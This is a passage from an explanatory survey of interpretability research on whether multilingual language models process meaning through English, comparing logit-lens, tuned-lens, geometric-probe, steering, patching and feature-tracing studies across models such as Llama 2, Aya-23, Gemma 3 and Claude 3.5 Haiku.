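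The token energy stayed flat in the middle layers while "flower" took the lead. It should have risen there if the model had settled on an English word, as it does when the model settles on a Chinese word at the end. Most of the hidden state apparently still held other information, such as the context and the language of the answer. Wendler and colleagues therefore think the middle layers work with concepts biased towards English, and that "flower" is simply the nearest word. They consider English a pivot language only "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

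The formula for the logit lens also explains how a small lean can look like complete dominance. The ratio of the two probabilities depends exponentially on the difference between the scores:

$$\frac{P_j(\text{flower})}{P_j(\text{花})} = e^{z_{\text{flower}} - z_{\text{花}}}$$

If "flower" scores three points more than 花, it is about 20 times as probable. A hidden state can therefore support the Chinese word nearly as much as the English one, while the lens shows almost only English.

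Token energy is evidence that the lens misses a lot, but it is weaker evidence for a language-neutral space. Even in the last layers, when the model is about to write a Chinese word, token energy reaches only 30%, so a state with a low value could still be specific to one language. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about the structure of the concept space. Their tasks also require only one word at a time, so the results cannot show whether a model translates whole questions, as a subordinate multilingual would.

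### Models that learned from less English

If "flower" comes first only because Llama 2 learned mostly from English, models with other training data should favour other languages in their middle layers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* They compared Llama 2 with eight models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. Four started as English-centred models and then continued training mainly on the language they specialise in, while the other four learned from a more even mix of languages from the start.

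Swallow is a version of Llama 2 with further training on text that was 90% Japanese and 10% English. LLM-jp-3 was trained from scratch on about 49% Japanese and 46% English. On Japanese gap-filling tasks, the lens gave English words in Llama 2's middle layers, a mixture of English and Japanese in Swallow's, and mostly Japanese in LLM-jp-3's. Most of the models with continued training still favoured English, even after a lot of training in another language.

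The results for translation are harder to reconcile with a fixed pivot language. When LLM-jp-3 translated the French word "préparation" into Chinese, the lens gave 準備, the Japanese word for preparation. For Llama 2, it gave the beginning of the English word in the same place. In general, the Japanese models showed more Japanese in the earlier middle layers when the source language was close to Japanese, and more in the later ones when the target language was. If the models translated everything through one dominant language, that language should not change from one pair to the next. The pattern makes more sense if the models work with shared concepts and the lens picks up the nearest words from whichever languages the model handles well.

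The lean can also affect which answer the middle layers favour. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked models in Japanese what month the school year starts in Japan. Llama 2's middle layers favoured September, when American schools usually start, and the correct answer, April, appeared only in later layers. In the 2025 study, the researchers asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country". Llama 2's final answer was English, while Swallow and LLM-jp-3 answered Japanese.

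"September" is not a translation of "April", so these examples show a difference in content, but they don't show that the model translated the question. A model trained on far more text about American schools than Japanese ones might favour "September" in any language. The 2025 study also used a small sample of 49 questions about cultural differences.

A simple experiment in the 2024 paper showed that language and meaning are partly separate in these vectors. The researchers took 30 English-Japanese word pairs and compared Swallow's hidden states after layer 26, where the lens usually gave English, with those after layer 40, where it gave Japanese. They averaged the differences into a single vector. Adding this vector to a layer-26 state changed the top words from English to Japanese but kept their meaning. The vector had large values in only a few of its 5,120 dimensions.

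Cohere's Aya-23 is a broader test because its developers trained it on 23 languages. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared its 8-billion-parameter version to Llama 3.1 and a Chinese adaptation of Llama 2. They ran 54 translation tasks and tracked 13 languages with the logit lens. When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, several languages appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Llama 3.1 showed mainly English until the last layers, while the Chinese adaptation showed mainly Chinese from early on.

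English was the strongest language even in Aya-23. This is less surprising in the English-to-Chinese example, where the prompt contains the English word. The Japanese reading also needs some caution, because Trinley and colleagues accept that a little overlap between the Japanese and Chinese tokens probably remained. Shared characters are a general problem for such studies, so *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which applies the lens to Japanese models, distinguishes only between English and non-English tokens.

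English still appears in newer models. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) extended the lens to whole generated answers. They decoded the most likely token at every position, joined the tokens into words and used software to identify each word's language. In Qwen-3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, English was the most common language until about layer 55, whatever the language of the question.

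But Qwen-3-32B often answered in English too. On the multiple-choice questions Tamo and colleagues used for this analysis, only 45% of its answers were in the language of the question. The English in its middle layers may therefore partly reflect the English answer it was about to write. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem with prompts that had one obvious answer in one language.

Tamo and colleagues found the opposite pattern in BLOOM, a deliberately multilingual model, where English stayed below 10% and the language of the question was strong in the early and late layers. The logit lens is known to fail on some models, including BLOOM, so this result may not show that the model works without English.

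### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of BLOOM's layers, the word the logit lens ranks as most likely is often the token the model has just read. The early layers would therefore look Arabic whenever the text is Arabic, without revealing anything about the model's next word. The lens also works poorly on GPT-Neo, an early open model, and on OPT, a small model from Meta.

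These failures arise because a model can represent the same information differently at different layers. The unembedding matrix suits the last layer, and applying it to earlier layers is more likely to give a wrong reading the further back one goes. The lens is also systematically biased toward some tokens. In GPT-Neo, Belrose and colleagues compared how often the lens predicted each token with how often the full model did. For most layers, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

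Belrose and colleagues didn't test whether the tokens the lens favours are English. If the lens favoured English tokens in general, "flower" could rank above 花 in the "fleur" example without the hidden state being any closer to English. But that bias wouldn't explain why "flower" ranks above every other English word. The lens is therefore more reliable for showing that the model has found the right meaning than for showing which language that meaning is in.

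The tuned lens corrects the mismatch between layers by transforming the hidden state before the output step:

$$P_j^{\text{tuned}}(t) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(U(A_j v_{i,j} + b_j)\big)_t$$

To build the tuned lens, researchers train a separate matrix $A_j$ and vector $b_j$ for each layer, while the model itself stays fixed. The matrix converts the hidden state into the form that the output step expects, and the vector stands in for the average effect of the remaining layers. Training brings the probabilities read from each layer as close as possible to those the model produces after its last layer. In tests on several models, Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and much better at predicting the next token. They also removed the directions in the hidden states that mattered most to the tuned lens, and found that these tended to matter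 to the model's own output too.

Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because it would hide the intermediate English step they were looking for. The lens is trained to match the model's final answer, which is 花 for the "fleur" prompt. It should therefore learn to convert a middle-layer state into 花 even if that state represents the English word "flower".

The objection is sound but limited, because the tuned lens applies the same matrix to every prompt. It can produce 花 only if the hidden state already contains some indication that the answer should be in Chinese. Target-language output at a middle layer therefore shows that this information is present, though it can't show that English is absent.

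### Three probes, three answers

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) asked whether different probes give the same result about a model's latent language when applied to the same hidden states. They tested up to 12 models in up to 27 languages with the raw logit lens, the tuned lens and a probe based on geometry. They used ordinary sentences, exam-style questions and single-word tasks like those of Wendler and colleagues.

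Ordinary text has no single correct next word to look up in each language, so for these prompts Bayazit and colleagues used each lens to generate a short continuation from a middle layer and classified its language with a language identifier. They took the hidden states from the middle of the prompt, whereas the single-word tasks take them from the end, just before the answer.

The third probe doesn't produce words. For each layer and language, Bayazit and colleagues collected hidden states from up to 100 prompts and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to them. A new hidden state then gets a probability for each language $\ell$ according to how well it fits:

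$$q(\ell) = \frac{N_\ell(v)}{\sum_k N_k(v)}$$

Here $N_\ell(v)$ is the density of language $\ell$'s distribution at the hidden state $v$. This is a Gaussian mixture model. Shani and Basirat had used the same method on BLOOM and mGPT.

To compare the probes, Bayazit and colleagues calculated a pivot rate, the share of prompts for which the language the probe rates most likely is not the language of the task. Suppose a probe assigns 60 of 100 Turkish prompts to Turkish, 30 to English and 10 to Arabic. The pivot rate is 40%, and English accounts for 30 percentage points of that. Despite the name, a high pivot rate doesn't establish that the content passed through another language.

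The probes disagreed systematically on the exam-style questions, none of which were in English. The raw lens gave much more weight to English than the tuned lens and the geometric probe did, and both of those favoured the language of the question. The gap between the raw lens and the geometric probe was widest from halfway to three quarters of the way through the layers, where Wendler and colleagues had found "flower". In Llama 3.1, for example, the raw lens still showed strong English there, while the geometric probe already favoured the language of the question.

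A made-up hidden state of four numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the model is translating "fleur" into Chinese and its state is (5, 3, 2, 0). The first number represents the meaning "flower", the second the fact that the word is French, and the third the instruction to answer in Chinese. The fourth makes Chinese tokens more likely, but the model sets it only in its last layers. The token vector for "flower" is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for 花 is (0.4, 0, 0, 1).

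- The raw lens gives "flower" a score of 5 and 花 a score of 0.4 × 5 = 2. English is about 20 times as probable.
- The tuned lens has learned that a 2 in the third place becomes, say, a 5 in the fourth by the last layer. It raises the score of 花 to 7, so Chinese is ahead.
- The geometric probe has learned that a 3 in the second place is typical of French text, so it assigns the state to French.

All three readings correctly describe the same vector, but none of them shows whether the model translated "fleur" into English. The raw lens finds the nearest word, the tuned lens predicts how the remaining layers will change the state, and the geometric probe identifies what kind of text the state came from.

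The geometric probe is biased against finding a detour through English. Its definition of Turkish at layer 20 comes from the model's states at that layer when it processes Turkish text. If the model had converted all Turkish text into something close to English by then, the probe would learn to label the converted states Turkish. It would label a state English only if that state were more typical of English text than of Turkish. Its low English readings are therefore evidence against the model making Turkish and English indistinguishable, but not against it translating Turkish into English while keeping a trace of the original language.

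At least some of the English seems to come from the models rather than the raw lens. Even the geometric probe assigned many of Aya-23's states, and some of Llama 2's, to English for a stretch of layers. The models also differed under the same probe. On the single-word translation tasks, Llama 2 often gave high probabilities to English words although neither the source nor the target language was English. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, a Swiss model that did best of the three on multilingual exam questions. The raw lens alone would not easily explain why the effect is weaker in models that are better at other languages.

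For a given model and probe, the results changed little between subjects such as science and the humanities. Instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests, did not consistently push the readings towards English. Bayazit and colleagues had expected it to, because the data for this stage is often less multilingual. They also followed two models through training and found that the probes rarely agreed on the most likely language at any point.

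Bayazit and colleagues can't say which probe is right, because a latent language is inferred and there is no ground truth to compare it with. They also tested only one geometric method, and different settings could change its values. They describe their models as having 7 to 9 billion parameters, though they also tested two smaller versions of GPT-2 and the slightly larger Mistral-Nemo. All of these are much smaller than the Llama 2 model that showed the clearest three-phase pattern, which has 70 billion parameters, so the dispute over probes remains untested at that scale.

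More readings of the same hidden states are unlikely to settle the matter, since a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by changing a state and watching the output. Qian and Scherrer (2026) did this in *Language Defaults Before Content*, where both the logit lens and experiments with copied hidden states pointed to an English default in the middle layers of Google's Gemma 3.

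## What changes when the hidden states are altered

In the made-up example of the "fleur" prompt, the geometric probe used the second number in the hidden state, which marked the word as French, but the later layers might not use that number. To find out, a researcher could set it to zero in the middle of the computation and let the model continue. If the answer is still 花, it didn't depend on the number. A different answer would show that it did, and would give a clue to what the later layers used the number for.

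### Steering and patching

Steering means adding a fixed vector to the hidden states while the model is writing:

$$v_{i,j} \leftarrow v_{i,j} + \gamma s_j$$

The steering vector $s_j$ represents a direction towards a topic or a language, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. To get a vector for love, a researcher can average the hidden states at layer $j$ over sentences about love and subtract the average over sentences about hate. Anything the two sets have in common, such as being in Dutch, mostly cancels out. If adding the vector makes the model bring up love after a neutral prompt, the vector has changed something that the later layers use. A very large $\gamma$ can create hidden states that never occur naturally, and the model may then repeat itself or write nonsense.

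Activation patching replaces a hidden state instead of nudging it. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt *S* and saves one state, then runs it on a target prompt *T* and overwrites a state there with the saved one:

$$v_{i,j}(T) \leftarrow v_{i',j}(S)$$

The rest of the run continues as usual. Suppose *S* is about a book and *T* about a lemon. If the model answers *T* with "book", the copied state carried the idea of a book in a form that the later layers could use. If it still answers "lemon", either the state didn't carry the idea of a book yet or the model used information from other tokens.

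### English steering vectors

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) considered whether a model works in a space centred on English, one that belongs to no language, or one that changes with the language of the prompt. They concluded that the space is centred on English.

The study first applied the logit lens to open-ended text instead of single words. Four open models each wrote 720 sentences by continuing prompts such as "Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'" ("The boat sailed smoothly on the"). When Llama 3.1's continuation mentioned the water, the lake and the sun, the lens showed all three nouns in English before the model wrote them in French. Small words such as "du" and "le" did not appear in English first.

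Schut and colleagues counted such cases by listing the English words that the lens found for each word the model wrote and having GPT-4o grade the closest match from 1 to 5. A word counted as passing through English if its closest match was a close synonym (4) or an exact translation (5). The table gives the share of words that met this standard.

| Model | Training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
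|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Mixtral (8x22B) | 5 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 8 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Aya-23 (35B) | 23 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The average falls as the number of training languages rises, but some individual figures don't follow this pattern. Aya-23 has a higher share for Dutch than Llama 3.1, although Aya-23 was trained on Dutch and Llama 3.1 was not. Mixtral's share for German is well above Llama 3.1's, although both models were trained on German. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely on English more because they have less room for separate representations. Aya-23 doesn't fit this explanation, since it has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 and the lowest average.

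GPT-4o looked only for English words, so nobody knows how often the same lists contained a German equivalent of a Dutch word. A share of 0.55 therefore doesn't show how English compared with other languages. GPT-4o also graded generously. One worked example in its instructions accepts "how" as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop", which means "on which". The researchers checked 100 grades by hand.

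In Aya-23 and Llama 3.1, nouns and verbs often passed through English, while prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did. These two models seem to choose nouns and verbs in a form close to English and handle the grammar in the language they are writing. If they composed an English sentence and then translated it, they would need English articles and prepositions too.

Schut and colleagues also saw a possible sign of planning in English. When Llama 3.1 continued the Dutch sentence "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own"), the lens showed "growing" several tokens before the model produced the Dutch verb "kweken" ("to grow"). But "telen" in the prompt also means "grow", so the English word may reflect the prompt rather than a plan.

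Researchers tested whether the English-like states affect the output by steering the models with topic vectors from each of the five languages. They built these vectors from 72 target words, such as "animal" and "thermodynamics", using ten example sentences per word in each language. A second vector pushed the model towards the desired output language. They counted steering as successful if the model's sentence contained the target word and didn't break down into repetition.

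English topic vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. For example, a vector from English sentences about animals was usually better than one from Dutch sentences at making a model mention an animal in Dutch. Steering in general worked at only 20–40% of the layers, but English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues argue that in a universal space, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

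This argument overlooks how accurately each vector captures its topic. The appendix to *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* puts the cosine similarity between topic vectors from different languages at about 0.8. Suppose each vector consists of a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length *r*, at right angles to the shared part and to each other. The similarity between two of them is then

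$$\frac{1}{1 + r^2} = 0.8$$

which gives $r = 0.5$. The shared part would be twice as long as the rest. If the model understands English sentences best, the unrelated part may be smaller for English, and English vectors would then steer best even in a space that all languages shared equally. Word length could add to the effect. The target words average 1.39 tokens in English and 2.12 in German in Llama 3.1, so the meaning of a German word may be spread over more hidden states.

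Part of the unrelated component seems to be about language, since Schut and colleagues made the topic vectors more similar by adding a language vector. But this result doesn't require the topic itself to be in English.

Later steering experiments show that a useful direction needn't come from English. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) tested directions for figurative language, such as metaphor, idiom and sarcasm, in two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Ministral 3. Directions from one language often worked in another, and sometimes matched or beat those from the output language. Bengali was an effective source even where steering did little for Bengali text. In Ministral 3, every source language improved the average result in the others. These results don't overturn the earlier ones, because a figure of speech is a different target from a single noun.

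*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compared 12 vectors that represent a language instead of a topic, and found that they worked best when they matched the language of the task. Average accuracy was 65.87 with the vector for the task's language, 63.59 with the nearest other language and 62.10 with the most distant one. Random vectors gave 62.43, so vectors for the wrong language did little or no better than random ones.

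Schut and colleagues' own experiment with capital cities also points to shared content. They took the hidden states for "The capital of Canada is" in English and in Dutch, and blended them in different proportions:

$$\alpha\, v_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, v_{\text{English}}$$

If each hidden state is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, every blend contains the whole Ottawa part and a mixture of the two language parts. The models' accuracy on the blends was generally between their accuracies in the two languages, which suggests that the fact survived the blending and is common to both languages. The models answered most often in English.

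### A concept averaged over languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) asked in *Separating Tongue from Thought* whether a model can change the concept without changing the language, or vice versa. They gave the smallest Llama 2 model two translation prompts, each with five worked examples. The source prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the target prompt was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the hidden state of the last token from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts.

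| Layer of the patch | Typical answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | book | Italian |

Before layer 12, the copied state does not change the answer. From layer 12, it carries the instruction to answer in Italian but not the concept of a book, so the model takes the concept of a lemon from the rest of the target prompt and names it in Italian. From about layer 17, the copied state carries both the language and the concept. At least in this task, then, Llama 2 determines the output language a few layers before the concept. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

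The middle row shows a new combination of concept and language, but two explanations remain. Llama 2 might represent the concept separately from the language and turn it into an Italian word at the end. Or it might have a French-specific representation of lemon and apply a French-to-Italian translation step. With ten languages, the first explanation requires ten ways of producing words, one per language, while the second requires 90 translation steps, one for each ordered pair of languages.

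To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept over several languages. They ran five prompts that translated the same word, such as "book", from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into various other languages. In each one they took the hidden states of the word itself, averaged them, and put the result in place of the lemon in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each state is a shared concept *c* plus a language part $d_i$, the average of *k* states is

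$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c + d_i) = c + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d_i$$

Averaging the hidden states for "book" across five languages keeps the concept at full strength while blending the language-specific parts. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would mix five different versions of the concept, and a step built for French words should have trouble using it.

The model translated hidden states averaged across language pairs better than a state from one prompt, giving a high probability to the Chinese word for "book" when the patch started anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15. Averaging over several prompts with the same language pair brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages and not merely from smoothing out differences between prompts. The result also held in the largest Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Aya-23. In another experiment, the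 models defined the averaged concepts about as well as when they were given the word directly.

Chinese was among the five source languages, so the average contained some trace of the Chinese word that the model then had to produce, which favours a positive result. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They used EuroLLM, a small model trained mainly on European languages, and followed it through 26 stages of training. For most language pairs, the model translated the averaged concept about as accurately as the original word or more accurately, and could do so from early in training.

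Körner and colleagues also scored the whole word instead of its first token and read many of the answers. They found that some of the apparent improvement had little to do with better translation. Without a patch, EuroLLM often copied the French "coin" into English instead of writing "corner", and translated "femme" as "woman" where the answer key had "wife". Patching in an average over several languages can make the model less likely to copy, or more likely to choose the expected sense of an ambiguous word. This makes the higher scores less impressive, though the model must still be able to use the averaged state to benefit from it.

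Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, mostly things one can draw. They mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as a word that a model might represent differently. A model that represents books and lemons the same way across languages may not do so for every idea.

### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers followed a chain of steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They broke the model's internal activity down into features, which are patterns that each tend to appear with one recognisable idea. They then traced which features activate which others when the model completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese.

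The central steps were the same in all three languages. Features for smallness and for opposites together activated features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language, partly from the opening quotation mark, and led the model to write "large", "grand" or 大. Of the 27 features that the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified diagrams of all three.

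The researchers then suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. Claude now gave a word for "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features taken from English, it gave the word for "cold" in each language. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym experiment needed an unnaturally strong intervention, about six times the normal activation, although it began to work at a similar strength in all three languages.

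To see whether this was limited to opposites, they compared the features active in paragraphs on many topics with those active in French and Chinese translations. Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, but those in the middle overlapped much more. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

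English still had a privileged place. The shared features for largeness had stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depended more on features specific to a particular word and language. The English quotation mark mostly worked by switching off features that would have suppressed "large". English is therefore something like a default, which the model uses unless something selects another language. This applies to the last step, where the model turns a concept into a word. The researchers did not find that Claude first produced the English word and then translated it into French.

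However, Anthropic acknowledges that the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Understanding each circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. The method could therefore miss a translation step, particularly in longer tasks.

### An English default before the content

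Qian and Scherrer separate the choice of language from the content more strictly in their experiments on Google's Gemma 3. They looked for sentences that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the last token's state at a single layer from the successful run into the failing one and observed what changed.

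A successful patch could supply the meaning of the sentence, or it could supply something more general, such as an instruction to write in English. Qian and Scherrer therefore compared states from different donors:

- The matched donor is the successful run on the same sentence.
- The shuffled donor is a successful run on a different sentence, in the same pair of languages.
- The mean donor is the average state over all the successful runs.

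If all three donors have the same effect, the copied state supplies something that doesn't depend on the sentence. If the matched donor does better than the others, its state supplies content. As a further check, the researchers subtracted the average failing state from the average successful one and added the difference as a steering vector.

In the 34-layer, 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, patches before layer 15 did almost nothing. Between layers 15 and 16, patches from runs that translated into English began to make the failing runs write English too. The researchers scored the output's overlap with the correct English translation from 0 to 100 and measured how much each patch added to the unpatched run's score. At layer 15, the matched donor added 8.0 points, the shuffled donor 7.8 and the mean donor 5.8. At layer 16, they added 28.5, 28.5 and 31.8 points. The steering vector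 had a similar effect. The state at layer 16 seems to carry a general push towards English that is the same for every sentence.

Content arrives one layer later. To isolate it, Qian and Scherrer patched between runs with the same target language, so the patch couldn't change the language. At layer 17, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor, a state from the wrong sentence, now made it 2.35 points worse. One would expect this if the state carried the wrong meaning.

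The difference is much larger on Belebele, a reading test with the same four-option questions in many languages. The researchers selected questions that Gemma 3 answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. When they patched the failing run with the matched donor, accuracy was 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, close to chance. Because the model answers only with a letter from A to D, the jump shows that its choice of answer is available at layer 17 and can carry over between languages, but not that the state contains the meaning of the whole passage.

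Patches toward most target languages other than English took effect much later, at around layer 24, and changed the output language less often. At best, 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian) to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. When the target was English, 68% to 94% of outputs switched. In two other models, the languages took effect in the same order but at different layers.

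| Model | Layers in total | English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama 3.1 the switch to English built up over several layers instead of happening at one, so its stages are less distinct.

The patches don't quite show that English is a default, because the donor runs were instructed to translate into English. They show that this instruction takes effect by layer 16, well before an instruction to write Russian would. The logit lens provides evidence that English appears without such an instruction. While Gemma 3 translated from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 near the end. However, these prompts contained English sentences, which could have encouraged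 English words. Other widely used languages in Latin script also took effect early, so the default isn't exclusively English.

This helps reconcile the results with the earlier patches in Llama 2, where Italian took effect at layer 12 of 32, before the concept. Italian belongs with the early group because it is widely used and written in Latin script. If Dumas and colleagues had used a source prompt that translated into Russian, the new language might have appeared only after the concept.

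Qian and Scherrer also found a case of information that a probe can detect but a patch can't use to change the output. They broke Gemma 3's states down into features, as Anthropic had done with Claude. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features accounted for 91–95% of the difference between states for closely related target languages, such as Nynorsk and Swedish. Yet changing the relevant features at the last token didn't change the language of the output. For English, copying the whole state switched the output in 76–97% of cases, but changing only the features identified with English had no effect. The model may use the information about Nynorsk at other tokens, which these patches didn't change. A layer number in the table therefore marks where information becomes effective at the last token, and the model may have computed it in an earlier layer and at another token.

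### An English-centred or a neutral space

Schut and colleagues say their results count against the idea of a universal concept space, which Dumas and colleagues defend. They suggest that the findings may differ because a model can encode a concept in a universal form without using that form when it writes, or because translating single words differs from generating open-ended text.

The first explanation applies to work with the logit lens, which only reads the states, but not to the patches. When Dumas and colleagues replaced the state for "lemon" with an averaged state for "book", the model wrote the Chinese word for "book", so it was using the averaged state. The difference in tasks matters more. A prompt with five worked examples specifies which language to write and which word to translate. In open-ended text, the model has to choose the content, so a preference for ideas that are common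 in English text is more likely to show. A test that consists only of nouns also can't show a difference between nouns and articles.

The choice of models explains less. Dumas and colleagues found that hidden states averaged across languages were usable in heavily English models such as Llama 2 and in the multilingual Aya-23, so a shared store of concepts doesn't depend on the balance of languages in the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports shared representations even in models with no dominant language. Models do differ in how strongly they lean toward English. Aya-23 passed fewer words through English than Gemma 2 did, and Trinley and colleagues found that it also drew on related languages when translating.

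The two groups disagree mostly because they define "universal" differently. Schut and colleagues count a space as universal if vectors from every language work equally well in it. Dumas and colleagues require only that the model can use a concept after its vectors are averaged across languages. A space can meet the second standard and fail the first. Suppose each language's version of a concept is the shared concept plus a deviation, and the deviation is smallest for English. Averaging over languages then gives a good version of the concept because the deviations partly cancel. An English vector also works well because its deviation is small. Both results would come from a single space that all languages share but that lies closer to English.

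Patching experiments in *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) point in a similar direction. In Aya Expanse and Llama 3, patches from English changed the output less than patches from other languages did, and English was also less affected by patches from other languages. The study suggests that these models may represent meaning more neutrally in English. If so, "English-centred" and "language-neutral" could both describe the same vectors.

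None of this establishes that the models translate through English, but the averaging experiment doesn't rule it out either. If Llama 2 turned the German "Buch", the Dutch "boek" and the Spanish "libro" into the English word "book", their average would also be "book", and the model could still translate it into Chinese. The experiment instead counts against a separate translation step for every pair of languages.

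Other results make translation through English less likely. The English signal in Gemma 3 is the same whatever the sentence says and takes effect before the content does, so it behaves like a setting for the output language rather than an English version of the sentence. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the path to the French answer ran from shared features for largeness to features for French words. Llama 3.1 and Aya-23 selected many nouns and verbs close to English, but few of the function words an English sentence would need. These results fit shared concepts with a lean towards English better than subordinate multilingualism, although only the Claude study traced the route from question to answer, and only for very short prompts.

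A more direct test would be a patching experiment with meanings that share a word in English but not in the other languages involved. Researchers could take the hidden state for 球棒, the Chinese word for a baseball bat, from a prompt that translates it into Korean, and copy it into a prompt that translates from French into German. A model that represents the object itself should answer "Schläger" (the sports bat). If it sometimes answered "Fledermaus" (the animal), it would almost certainly have gone through the English word "bat".

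## How training data and tokenizers produce the lean towards English

The lean towards English could have several causes. English may be special because the web has more varied text in English than in any other language. Or a model might lean the same way towards any language that dominated its training. Languages may share features for a separate reason, which is that a network with limited room can save space by using the same features for the same idea. Separating these causes requires comparing models that differ only in their mix of training languages. Finished models such as Llama 2, BLOOM and Aya-23 also differ in size, age and tokenizer.

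### The same model with and without English

For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse and colleagues trained small models with 12 layers and 178 million parameters on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the other four languages shared the rest equally. They trained another model on those four languages alone. They built the tokenizer from equal amounts of text in all five languages and used it for all four English mixtures, so the tokenizer can't have caused the differences between those models.

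They then broke the models' activity down into features, as Anthropic had done with Claude, and measured how widely the languages shared each one. If a feature $f$ is active in $A_\ell(f)$ text samples from language $\ell$, its score is

$$H(f) = -\sum_\ell p_\ell \log p_\ell, \qquad p_\ell = \frac{A_\ell(f)}{\sum_k A_k(f)}$$

The score is zero for a feature that is active in only one language and highest for one that is equally active in all five. In every mixture, features near the beginning and end of the model scored low and those in the middle scored high. The model trained without English showed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Shared middle layers therefore don't require English or any other dominant language.

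Harrasse and colleagues call this a property of the architecture. That claim may be too strong, because their smaller four-layer models, trained on translated children's stories, showed no such rise and fall. The score also measures only how widely languages share a feature, not whether the feature lies closer to one of them. The curves could therefore be identical even if the lean towards English grows with its share of the training data.

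The study does report such growth. Features specific to the other languages overlapped with those specific to English by about 77% in the 20% model and 84% in the 90% model. But these percentages don't fit the study's definition, which counts a feature as French if at least half of the samples that activate it are French. A feature could then be both French and English only if its samples were split exactly in half, so the overlap should be close to zero. The overlap may still be greater in the 90% model.

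The circuits for single prompts are easier to interpret. When the models had to complete "The opposite of 'men' is", two routes competed, one through features that connect men with women and one that copied "men". In the 90% English model, the connecting features were missing from the Arabic circuit, and the model got the answer wrong. They appeared in Arabic once the English share was down to 50%. Adding them to the hidden states of the failing model produced the right answer, although the researchers tried a range of strengths and picked the one that worked best.

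This failure looks more like weakness in Arabic than like translation. The 90% model had the features it needed and used them in English, but the Arabic prompt didn't activate them. This resembles the weak links from words to concepts that psychologists describe in second-language learners. Balancing the data strengthened the model's links, but even in the 20% model the relevant features were more active in English than in the other languages. When Harrasse and colleagues trained a model further on Arabic, German or Chinese, the features changed most in the last layers, where the model turns shared concepts into words.

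### A Chinese model that leans towards Chinese

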